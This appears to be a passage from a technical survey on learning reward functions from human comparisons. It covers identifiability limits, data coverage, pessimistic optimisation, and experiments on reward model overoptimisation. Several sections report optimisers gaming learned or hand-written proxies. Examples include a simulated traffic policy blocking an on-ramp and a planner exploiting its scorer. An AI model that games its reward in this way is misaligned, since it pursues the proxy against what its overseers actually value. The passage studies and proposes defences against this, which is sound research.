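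For two models, they find that the number of tests needed for high confidence is proportional to 8/D². D is the distance, in standard deviations of the noise, from the true difference in scores to the nearest difference that would change the answer. With a weighted sum of objectives, D is the weighted difference between the models' scores divided by the length of the weight vector.

Suppose two models differ by one standard deviation on each of five equally weighted objectives. If one model is ahead on all five, D is 5/√5, or √5, and 8/D² is 1.6. Testing on a single objective would give 8, so using all five requires a fifth as many tests. But if the first model is ahead on three objectives and behind on two, D is 1/√5 and 8/D² is 40. Using all five then requires five times as many tests as using one, because the differences mostly cancel.

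The ranking rule matters as much as the number of objectives. Some designers want the Pareto-optimal set, which contains every model that no other model matches or beats on all objectives. Others rank the objectives by priority and use the second only to break ties on the first. Xue and colleagues describe some pairs of models where it is easier to show that both are Pareto-optimal than to find the winner by priority, and other pairs where it is harder.

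They also give an algorithm that concentrates tests where they are most informative, and prove that it needs the fewest possible tests as the required confidence approaches certainty. They tried it in a simulation with four language models, whose average scores on five criteria came from published ratings by GPT-4. The algorithm needed about 61,800 tests on average to find the model with the highest weighted sum of scores, compared with 87,600 when it tested all the models equally. It made no errors in 500 trials.

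A designer who worries that she has left out a quantity can measure more quantities in each test, and this sometimes reduces the number of tests she needs. But for most pairs of real models, comparing them by a weighted sum or by Pareto-optimality took more tests than comparing them on the single criterion that separated them best.

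## What comparisons reveal, and whether they cover what the optimiser finds

The doctor's search worked because two quantities described everything she cared about, and because she could compare any classifier the designer chose to build. The designer of a chatbot has neither advantage. She collects judges' choices between pairs of answers, fits an objective to them and optimises it, which may lead to answers unlike any the judges saw. The fitted objective can fail on those answers because comparisons of a given kind may leave part of the true objective undetermined, however many she collects, or because the comparisons may include hardly any of the answers that the optimiser will choose.

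### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose a judge who never makes mistakes prefers outcome A to B and B to C. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, B could be worth 0.9 or 0.1. The judge would give the same ranking in both cases, so repeating the questions would not show which value is correct.

The difference matters once a system has to take risks. A coin flip between A and C is worth 0.5 on average, so the system should choose B if B is worth 0.9 and flip the coin if B is worth 0.1.

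Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar case in a proof. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a risk that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing gives a reward of −10. If winning gives 11, the risk averages 0.5, and if winning gives 9, the risk averages −0.5. In both cases a perfect judge ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so even an infinite set of such rankings can't show which action is better.

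The same problem arises without chance events when a designer must accept worse answers to some prompts to get a better answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two chatbots on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better answers to the other two, each worth an extra 0.2. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only rankings of answers to the same prompt can always find the most preferred model.

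The theorem holds only if the designer has to make such trade-offs. If one of the models she could build gives the best answer to every prompt, rankings are enough to identify it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) similarly notes that two objectives that rank all answers the same way lead to the same fine-tuned policy when there is no penalty for moving away from the original policy.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that trade-offs occur in practice. They followed 100 prompts through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall training loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts rose, so training fitted some comparisons at the expense of others. The answers to those prompts did not necessarily get worse, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the judges' choices, not the quality of its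 answers.

### Sizes inferred from noise

The Bradley–Terry model uses the judges' inconsistency to assign sizes to preferences, although it does not fix a zero point. If judges choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, the model places A about 1.0 above B and B about 4.6 above C. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, B is therefore at 0.82.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a noisy judge can thus reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. If judges follow the formula exactly and compare every pair of possible sequences of events many times, their choices determine the reward for everything that can happen. Error-free choices between the same sequences can reveal little more than how the judge ranks them. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy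 choices depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

If the judges' noise follows a normal distribution instead of the logistic one that Bradley–Terry assumes, the same choices put B at 0.79. A gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C is worth 0.80, so the designer should choose B if the noise is logistic and the gamble if it is normal. She could test the assumptions by checking how often judges choose C over A. But the expected rate is 0.4% with logistic noise and 0.2% with normal noise, so she would need thousands of comparisons of that pair.

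The noise may also have little to do with how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements about the same size because judges choose them about equally often. Most datasets also compare each pair only once, which doesn't show how often judges would prefer each answer. A reward model can estimate that frequency by pooling similar pairs, but the estimate still reflects how easily judges can tell the answers apart.

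Frequencies are no more informative when they come from disagreement between judges. If 60% of judges prefer one answer, they may care slightly while the other 40% care a great deal, or the reverse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that populations can produce identical comparison data even when the answers affect their welfare in quite different ways.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers directly how much better one answer is than another. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, they had five people state how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labellers reported that this took only 6–10% longer than choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

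The result suggests that the stated amounts contain consistent information that plain choices lack. But the test favours a model trained on the same kind of answer, and no money changed hands. The other argument against Bradley–Terry, that the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution, is weaker. Bradley–Terry assumes that distribution for the noise in a judge's choice between two given answers, not for the sizes of the improvements in a dataset.

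### Outcomes and policies

A judge can show how much more she values one outcome than another, without naming a number, if the designer asks her to choose between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works if her preferences meet a few conditions. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. A small enough change in the probabilities must not reverse a clear preference. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change which she prefers. Each outcome then has a value such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average value. Her preferences fix these values except for the zero point and unit of the scale, which the designer can choose.

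To find B's value, the designer asks the judge to choose between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, varying p between questions. B's value is the p at which she is indifferent. Asking only whether she prefers B to a coin flip between A and C is enough to tell a value of 0.9 from one of 0.1.

A policy is a gamble of this kind, because it gives each outcome a probability. Comparing policies can therefore answer questions that comparing outcomes can't. In Knox and colleagues' example, the judge only has to say whether she prefers the risky policy or the safe one. The search for the doctor's metric also relied on comparing gambles, since each classifier gave patients some chance of a missed cancer and some chance of a false alarm. If the doctor had said only that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, the designer would not have learned how much worse.

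Whitfill and Slocum likewise conclude that finding the best chatbot requires preferences over models. One choice between their two models would show that the medical correction outweighs the two small improvements. But thousands of prompts create too many trade-offs to ask about one by one, so the designer needs an assumption that links them, such as that the doctor cared about only two quantities.

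The judge must also evaluate the gamble rather than its result. Someone who sees a person buy a winning lottery ticket may prefer that to not buying one, even though buying it was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues propose a model in which people judge decisions, preferring behaviour that falls less far short of the best available choice. Such a judge prefers the risk to playing safe if a win is worth 11, even when she sees the risk lose, and prefers playing safe if a win is worth 9, even when she sees the risk pay off. Knox and colleagues prove that enough comparisons of this kind always identify the best policies, with or without noise.

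The proof assumes that the judge already recognises good decisions. Knox and colleagues concede that this is less true where she has less expertise. The designer learns whether the risk is worthwhile only because the judge has already worked it out.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

A designer rarely needs to know the true reward exactly. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. They show that a judge's preferences between gambles over complete sequences of events determine the reward except for its unit of measurement, its value for events that can never occur, and *potential shaping*, which adds reward when an agent enters a situation and subtracts it when the agent leaves. None of these affects which policy is best in the environment where the judge made the comparisons.

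The missing zero point can change which behaviour the optimiser favours. Knox and colleagues describe a robot that loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Suppose judges compare video clips of equal length. Adding 2 points to every step raises the totals of both clips in a pair equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the robot now gains 1 point per step, so it will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Comparing clips of different lengths would expose the error, because the added points would no longer cancel. A chatbot that receives one score per complete answer does not have this problem.

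Even complete information about policies can become unreliable when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and each is truly worth 1. A learned reward of 101 for X and −99 for Y also averages 1. A policy's value in that environment depends only on the average, so comparing policies there cannot distinguish the learned reward from the true one. If the probability of X rises to 60% in another environment, the learned reward averages 21, while the true value is still 1.

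Skalse and colleagues prove this for any data that depend only on such averages, provided the reward can depend on where an action leads. Wherever the transition probabilities change, the learned reward may give an action any value. In the example, the designer could remove the ambiguity by also asking the judge to compare X with Y. Comparisons of outcomes and comparisons of policies can thus each supply information the other lacks.

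### Options compared only once

The results so far assume unlimited data. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), for example, assumes that every pair of behaviours appears infinitely often. Actual datasets omit most pairs, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry identifies differences in reward only among the options that the comparisons cover. If judges compare poems with poems and code with code, as in an example from *ResponseRank* (2025), their choices give no basis for comparing a poem with code.

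Comparing an option only rarely can do more harm than not comparing it at all. Suppose judges compare A with B 1,000 times and choose A 600 times, which puts A's Bradley–Terry score about 0.4 above B's. They compare a new option D with B only once and choose D. The higher D's score, the more probable that choice is under the model. Raising D's score therefore always improves the fit under maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a reward model to observed choices. If the engineer caps the scores, D's score rises to the cap, and an optimiser picks D either way.

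Suppose there are 100 such options, each truly 2 points worse than B, and judges compare each with B once. Each has a 12% chance of winning, so about 12 should win, and the chance that none does is about three in a million. The optimiser will almost certainly choose an option much worse than B, and another million comparisons of A with B would not prevent this.

A Bayesian designer would avoid the infinite score. If she expects score differences to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, she estimates after a single win that D is about 0.41 above B, with a standard deviation of 0.91. Her estimate for A is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The two estimates are nearly equal, although she knows far more about A.

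### Low error with high regret

Reward models score options by their features, so they can learn about an option that nobody has compared. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that this doesn't remove the problem. Its proof uses four options, which can stand for four answers to a medical question. An answer may contain a wild guess, worth −1, and may have a friendly tone, worth 0.1.

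| Answer | True value | Learned score after one misleading choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, friendly | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Guess, not friendly | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| No guess, not friendly | 0 | 0 |
| No guess, friendly | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, judges compare the two guesses with each other 999 times and the unfriendly guess with the plain answer once. A judge who follows Bradley–Terry will choose the guess in that one comparison 27% of the time. If the judge does, maximum likelihood gives guessing the largest positive weight allowed, which typically leads to the scores in the last column. The optimiser then chooses the friendly guess and loses 1.0 compared with the best answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large the dataset gets, as long as it includes only one comparison between the unfriendly guess and the plain answer.

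This reward model would pass an ordinary test, because its predicted probabilities are off by only about 0.0005 on average over comparisons drawn in the same proportions. It predicts the common comparison almost perfectly, but in the rare one it gives the guess an 80% chance of winning when the true chance is 27%.

Suppose a reward model's average error on the data is ε, and the comparison that matters to the optimiser makes up a fraction q of the data. The error on that comparison can be as large as ε/q, because all the error could fall there. If the average error is 0.001, the error is at most 0.002 on a comparison that makes up half the data, but it can be as large as 1 on one that makes up a thousandth. If q is zero, the average error puts no limit on the error for that comparison.

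A toy simulation illustrates this with many features. A simulated person cares about five quantities, and her true objective is a randomly generated polynomial with 1,024 coefficients. She ranks 20 randomly chosen situations, with slight errors. The system fits the simplest polynomial that reproduces her ranking and scores any two situations at least 1 apart. It then looks for the best of 1,000 new situations.

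In about a quarter of 100 runs, the situation the system rated highest was truly among the best 100, more than twice the rate for a random choice. In another quarter, it was among the worst 200, where a random choice would land a fifth of the time. Optimising the learned objective may therefore be slightly more dangerous than choosing at random, though with only 100 runs the difference between 25 and 20 could easily be chance. The ranking was informative, but 20 situations can't determine 1,024 coefficients, and the optimiser was about as likely to benefit from the gaps as to be badly misled by them.

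### Pessimistic estimates

Zhu and colleagues address this by optimising a pessimistic estimate. The designer first finds the set of objectives that fit the comparisons reasonably well. She then applies the worst-case rule, choosing the policy whose lowest value across that set is highest. For the two options above, a pessimist who subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate values A at 0.34 and D at −0.50, and so chooses A.

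The guarantee follows from a short chain. If the true objective is in the set,

true value of chosen policy ≥ its lowest value ≥ lowest value of the best policy.

The first inequality holds because a policy's lowest value can't exceed its true value. The second holds because the designer chose the policy with the highest lowest value. She therefore loses at most the difference between the best policy's true value and its lowest value. This difference depends only on how much the comparisons reveal about the best policy. Uncertainty about bad policies does no harm, because it only makes the designer less likely to choose them.

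For a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, Zhu and colleagues prove that, leaving aside a small correction term,

loss ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × coverage term,

where n is the number of comparisons and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage term is small if the comparisons vary in the features that distinguish the best policy from a reference point, and large if they rarely do. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

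In the medical example, judges never see the best answer, which is friendly and contains no guess. The comparisons still cover it well, because its advantage over the plain answer is its friendly tone, and the judges compared otherwise identical answers with and without that tone 999 times. The pessimistic method's loss therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, while maximum likelihood keeps failing. But this assumes that a friendly tone is worth as much in a careful answer as in a wild guess.

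*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier theory required historical data to cover every policy the learner might consider, which is rarely realistic, and that researchers later showed that covering the target policy can suffice. A designer can't check in advance whether her data cover the best policy, since she doesn't know which it is. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well.

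A designer can score each policy by its smallest improvement over the baseline across all the objectives consistent with the comparisons, and keep the baseline if no policy scores above zero. If the true objective is one of those objectives, her choice can't do worse than the baseline. But she will also reject good policies that the comparisons don't cover.

The guarantee holds only if the set contains the true objective, which it may not if judges don't follow Bradley–Terry or if the reward depends on features the designer left out. Zhu and colleagues' extension to rewards that aren't weighted sums contains an error term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they describe removing it as an open problem. Their algorithm also can't be applied directly to neural networks. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy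 near the data. But distance from the original policy is not a measure of uncertainty, because a policy can move a long way in a direction that judges have compared thousands of times, or a short way in one they have hardly compared.

Theorists have since asked what happens when judges evaluate only complete sequences of actions. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that one can turn these evaluations into rewards for single steps if the data cover the individual situations and actions of a good policy, even if they rarely contain its complete sequences. This holds when the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its steps. For other objectives, according to the paper, learning from outcomes may require an impractical amount of data.

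Another approach is to reweight the existing comparisons as the policy changes, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes. Comparisons that resemble the new policy's answers count for more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons concern a kind of answer that will make up half of the new policy's output. After reweighting, the dataset provides only about as much information as 400 equally weighted comparisons. Reweighting makes the reward model's training focus on the kinds of answers the new policy gives, but it doesn't add comparisons where the dataset has none.

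### Requesting new comparisons

All these limits are less severe if the designer can ask the judges for more comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose difference in features the existing data cover least. In the medical example, that means comparing the unfriendly guess with the plain answer again. Making 20 such comparisons instead of one reduces the chance that guessing does not come out behind from 27% to about 2%, which no number of repetitions of the common comparison could do.

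The designer can also use the optimiser to generate the answers that judges compare. She optimises the policy for a while, asks judges to compare its new answers, updates it and repeats. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that works this way. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so its answers vary more in the ways that matter for the target, and the next batch of comparisons is more informative.

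They describe coverage with a number C, which is 1 if the sampled answers vary in the relevant features as much as the target policy's do, and larger if they vary less. A learner that only sees samples from the initial policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to get within ε of the target. If it gets fresh samples in each round, it needs on the order of C × log(1/ε) in total. For ε = 0.01, these are about 10,000 × C and 4.6 × C, ignoring constants that differ between the two results.

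Fresh comparisons thus allow greater precision with few additional comparisons, but the first batch must still be large enough to make up for the initial lack of coverage. It must contain at least about C comparisons, and C can grow exponentially with the distance between the initial policy and the target. If the initial policy almost never produces the best kind of answer, the judges won't see it, and the procedure has no step that deliberately searches for it. Kim and colleagues also construct a method that selects informative pairs before training and finishes in two rounds regardless of C. For this method, the designer must know the relevant features and be able to produce answers with any combination of them.

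Their target is also cautious, since it is the policy that best balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. They assume that this policy is among those they consider and that the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They also mention evidence that repeated training on one AI judge's verdicts can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

For the 100 bad options, a modest number of new comparisons solves the problem. About 12 of them won their only comparison. If judges compared each of these with B another 20 times, about 240 questions in total, almost none would still look better than B. This works because judges can inspect an option before anyone acts on it, which is easy with a chatbot's answer. If the option is a policy whose effects appear only after years of use, the comparison may come too late to prevent them.

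## Experiments on optimising objectives learned from comparisons

Most experiments on objectives learned from comparisons simulate the judge with a gold reward model or the scoring rule of a simulated environment. Such a judge may give some random answers, but it has no biases, because its scores define true value.

### The first overoptimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that researchers had often seen overoptimisation but had not measured it carefully, because human comparisons are expensive. They replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which compared 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions and always chose the higher-scoring answer. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these choices, then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

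They chose their curve for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd), using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold score well. For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

R = d(α − β log d).

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the initial score at d = e^(α/β). The score therefore drops below its initial value at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the multiples are 2 and 4. Gao and colleagues caution that the second formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

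Enlarging the reward model or adding comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once had no effect, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score. They tried only these two sizes.

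A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

The overoptimisation curve also appears in systems without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall for methods such as DPO.

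Some evidence from human judges suggests that mild optimisation helps. OpenAI reports that best-of-4 sampling significantly increased people's preference for answers from WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. Best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites. Best-of-4 and best-of-64 move only about 0.6 and 3.2 nats from the baseline policy, so these results don't show how people would judge answers from policies much further away.

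### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. After M comparisons, a policy that moves at most K nats from a baseline that ignores value can gain at most

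σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives two limits on the policy's gain, and the smaller one applies. The first is σ√(2K), because a policy that stays within K nats of the baseline can't favour good answers strongly enough to gain more. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. It can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows very slowly as M increases. If σ and p are both 1, this second limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

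Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a simulated judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The judge compared answers to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any n.

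For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern persisted with larger proxies, with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and when the judge answered at random often enough to change a third of its choices.

More comparisons still help, but with rapidly diminishing returns. The safe amount of optimisation depends on the data as well as the method, since Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to log M. OpenAI's figure of about 10 nats for reinforcement learning therefore reflects the data and models it had at the time.

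The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it explained slightly more than a curve in √(log M) when the judge's choices were noisy. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. Best-of-8,192 moves only about 8 nats from the baseline, so the experiment would have missed any peak beyond that.

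The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The proxy in its proof is each answer's average true value given the comparisons, which is the calibrated estimate that supporters of averaging recommend. Optimising that estimate harder never lowers the expected true value. If the gold score falls, the trained reward model must be one that estimates true value from the comparisons less well than the proof assumes.

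### A planner that exploits its scorer

Robots can also use planning to optimise objectives learned from comparisons. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies a planner that considers 256 variations on a baseline policy's plan at every step. The planner simulates each variation for 20 steps, scores it with a reward model, and then carries out the first action of a weighted average of the plans. A lower "temperature" gives more weight to the plans with the highest scores, so the planner optimises the reward model more strongly.

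The tasks were simulated, and the simulator's reward measured true value. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of two running and hopping robots, and agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs. For a robot arm, the comparisons came from either a noisy simulated judge that was right on 86–88% of pairs or the two authors, who didn't know the true ranking. The planner used the simulator itself to predict the results of its actions, so errors about physics can't explain its failures.

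| Task and comparisons | Baseline policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 by crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 by crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 by one author | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

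Hard search with the learned reward did worse than the baseline in every row. On the hopper, even a planner with the true reward did worse than the baseline, because it looked only 20 steps ahead and didn't predict that the robot would fall over. In the other rows, hard search with the true reward beat the baseline, so the loss came from the learned reward. But on another task, opening a window, hard search with the learned reward raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of comparisons.

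The most accurate reward model produced the worst result. When the author chose between the two options in a pair, the choice matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the model trained on these choices predicted 97% of held-out choices correctly. Yet in all 20 runs of hard search, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle and the drawer stayed shut.

Bakshi and Bose traced much of the problem to 55 pairs that the author had called ties. When they trained the model on the true order of all 300 pairs, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, but it never opened when they left out the ties. The planner has to choose between very similar plans, so it needs information about close pairs, which are the hardest for a person to judge.

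Held-out accuracy was generally a poor guide to how well a reward model would score the planner's proposals. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on 500 simulated comparisons ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The hopper's reward model had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

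Within each task, true return roughly followed a curve of the same form as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n. But with 500 comparisons, true return on the drawer and plate tasks fell as soon as optimisation began, so even a little optimisation against a learned proxy can do harm. On the drawer task, the initial slope turned positive at about 1,200 comparisons, and with 2,000, hard search raised true return from 899 to 948. On the plate task, hard search with 2,000 comparisons still lowered true return from 977 to 319.

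### How hard the planner can safely search

Bakshi and Bose derive a bound that explains why hard search is risky. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the proposed plans, and let s measure how unevenly the planner weights them. Then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × s.

If the planner divides its weight equally among the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The best of 256 plans scores about 2.8 above the mean, but s is about 16, so the guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. The best half of the plans have a mean score only 0.8 above the overall mean, but s is 1, so the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no weighting guarantees a gain.

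A designer doesn't know σ, but can estimate it by asking someone to pick the better proposal in each of 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the reward model orders 75 of the pairs correctly, its estimated correlation with true value is 0.71, so σ is about 71% of the standard deviation of the reward model's scores. The planner then searches as hard as the bound allows for that σ.

With rankings based on the true return, this planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86–94% of the baseline's return. It was safe partly because it searched little, and with the reward model trained on human comparisons it did not search at all. A judge can't reveal errors that she shares with a reward model she trained. When the author who had trained that model also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied on the model too much and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs.

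These experiments used small networks and two human labellers for the arm, and most results are averages of only ten runs, but the failure recurred in other setups. A reward model using camera images was almost as accurate on held-out pairs, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

### What new comparisons should achieve

In the planner study, the most effective remedy was to collect comparisons of the planner's own behaviour. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 existing comparisons, ran the planner against it, and then collected another 250 comparisons of the resulting behaviour. Hard search on the drawer task then achieved a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 comparisons came from the original data, but this was still below the baseline's 898. Penalising disagreement within an ensemble as well raised the return to 975.

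Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning gives a prediction for repeated rounds. Suppose a designer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If every round follows the same curve, each adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, the gold score's new peak is k times as high and k times as far from the initial policy. With four rounds, the policy could therefore move four times as far, or to 16 times the KL divergence, before the gold score fell. On this account, new comparisons raise the peak and postpone overoptimisation but don't prevent it.

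The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the rounds became too short. It also implies no change in regressional error, which they attribute to α, because k doesn't affect α.

### Repairing a hand-written proxy

A designer can also use new comparisons to correct a proxy she has written herself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method called preference-based reward repair, which keeps the original proxy and trains a neural network to add a correction to the reward for each step.

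Each round has three stages:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask the judge to compare complete runs of this policy with runs of a baseline policy.
3. Update the correction using all the comparisons so far.

Suppose the proxy for a traffic system is average speed, and the policy learns to have autonomous cars block a motorway on-ramp. The proxy gives a run of this policy 10 points and a baseline run 6, but the judge prefers the baseline run. The correction to the proxy could lower the first score below 6 or raise the second above 10. Raising the second would reward everything the baseline did, including its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the preferred run's score, so the correction mainly lowers the other score. They also penalise changes to both scores when the proxy already ranks the runs correctly.

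These penalties suit proxies that overrate bad behaviour, which according to the paper is the usual cause of reward hacking. The penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can eventually also correct a proxy that underrates good behaviour.

Their theorem offers protection against a loss below baseline. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is worth at least as much as the baseline policy. The theorem needs several assumptions:

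- The two penalties fade to nothing.
- The judge makes no mistakes and prefers the run with less regret, meaning the run whose decisions gave up less value compared with the best available ones.
- In each round, the judge compares every possible run of the trained policy with every possible run of the baseline, and there are finitely many of each.
- The corrected reward agrees with every comparison so far, and the policy is optimal for it.

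If the policy hasn't changed, the judge has already compared its runs with the baseline's, and the corrected reward is consistent with those verdicts. The policy is optimal for that reward, so its runs have zero regret under it, and no baseline run can have less. The judge therefore can't have preferred any baseline run to any of the policy's runs, which means the policy's runs have no more true regret than the baseline's. A policy's average regret is exactly the amount by which its value falls short of the best policy's, so the policy's true value is at least as high as the baseline's.

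The theorem doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing, or that it will improve on the baseline. If the baseline is weak, the guarantee is weak too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would judge complete runs by regret. Their experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they used a simulated judge that compared total rewards and made random errors.

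The researchers tested the method on the pandemic, blood glucose, traffic and tomato simulations that others have used to study reward hacking. The proxies had serious flaws. For example, the pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the glucose proxy gave more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health. The researchers measured true value with each simulator's ground-truth reward and averaged the results over three training runs.

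The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the baseline policy in all four environments. The method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. In every environment except the traffic simulation, it beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the baseline policy was a randomly initialised network.

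The comparisons with the baseline seem important. A rival method also learned a correction to the proxy, but it compared runs of the current policy with each other, choosing pairs whose ranking was most uncertain. It did worse even with many comparisons. If every run of a policy blocks the on-ramp, comparing those runs with each other can't show that the judge prefers to leave it open.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also optimised the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. True value stayed level or rose in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in the glucose simulation it eventually fell. The repaired rewards were reliable for the policies produced during the repair, but the glucose reward was not reliable for the policies that further optimisation reached.

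### Repeated rounds with language models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of training and optimising a proxy, using a language model with 410 million parameters as the policy. A reward model with 7 billion parameters acted as judge and measured true value, while most of the proxies had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the judge compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it by reinforcement learning. They usually repeated the experiment with eight random seeds.

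After one round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. The best results came from training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every version tested still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

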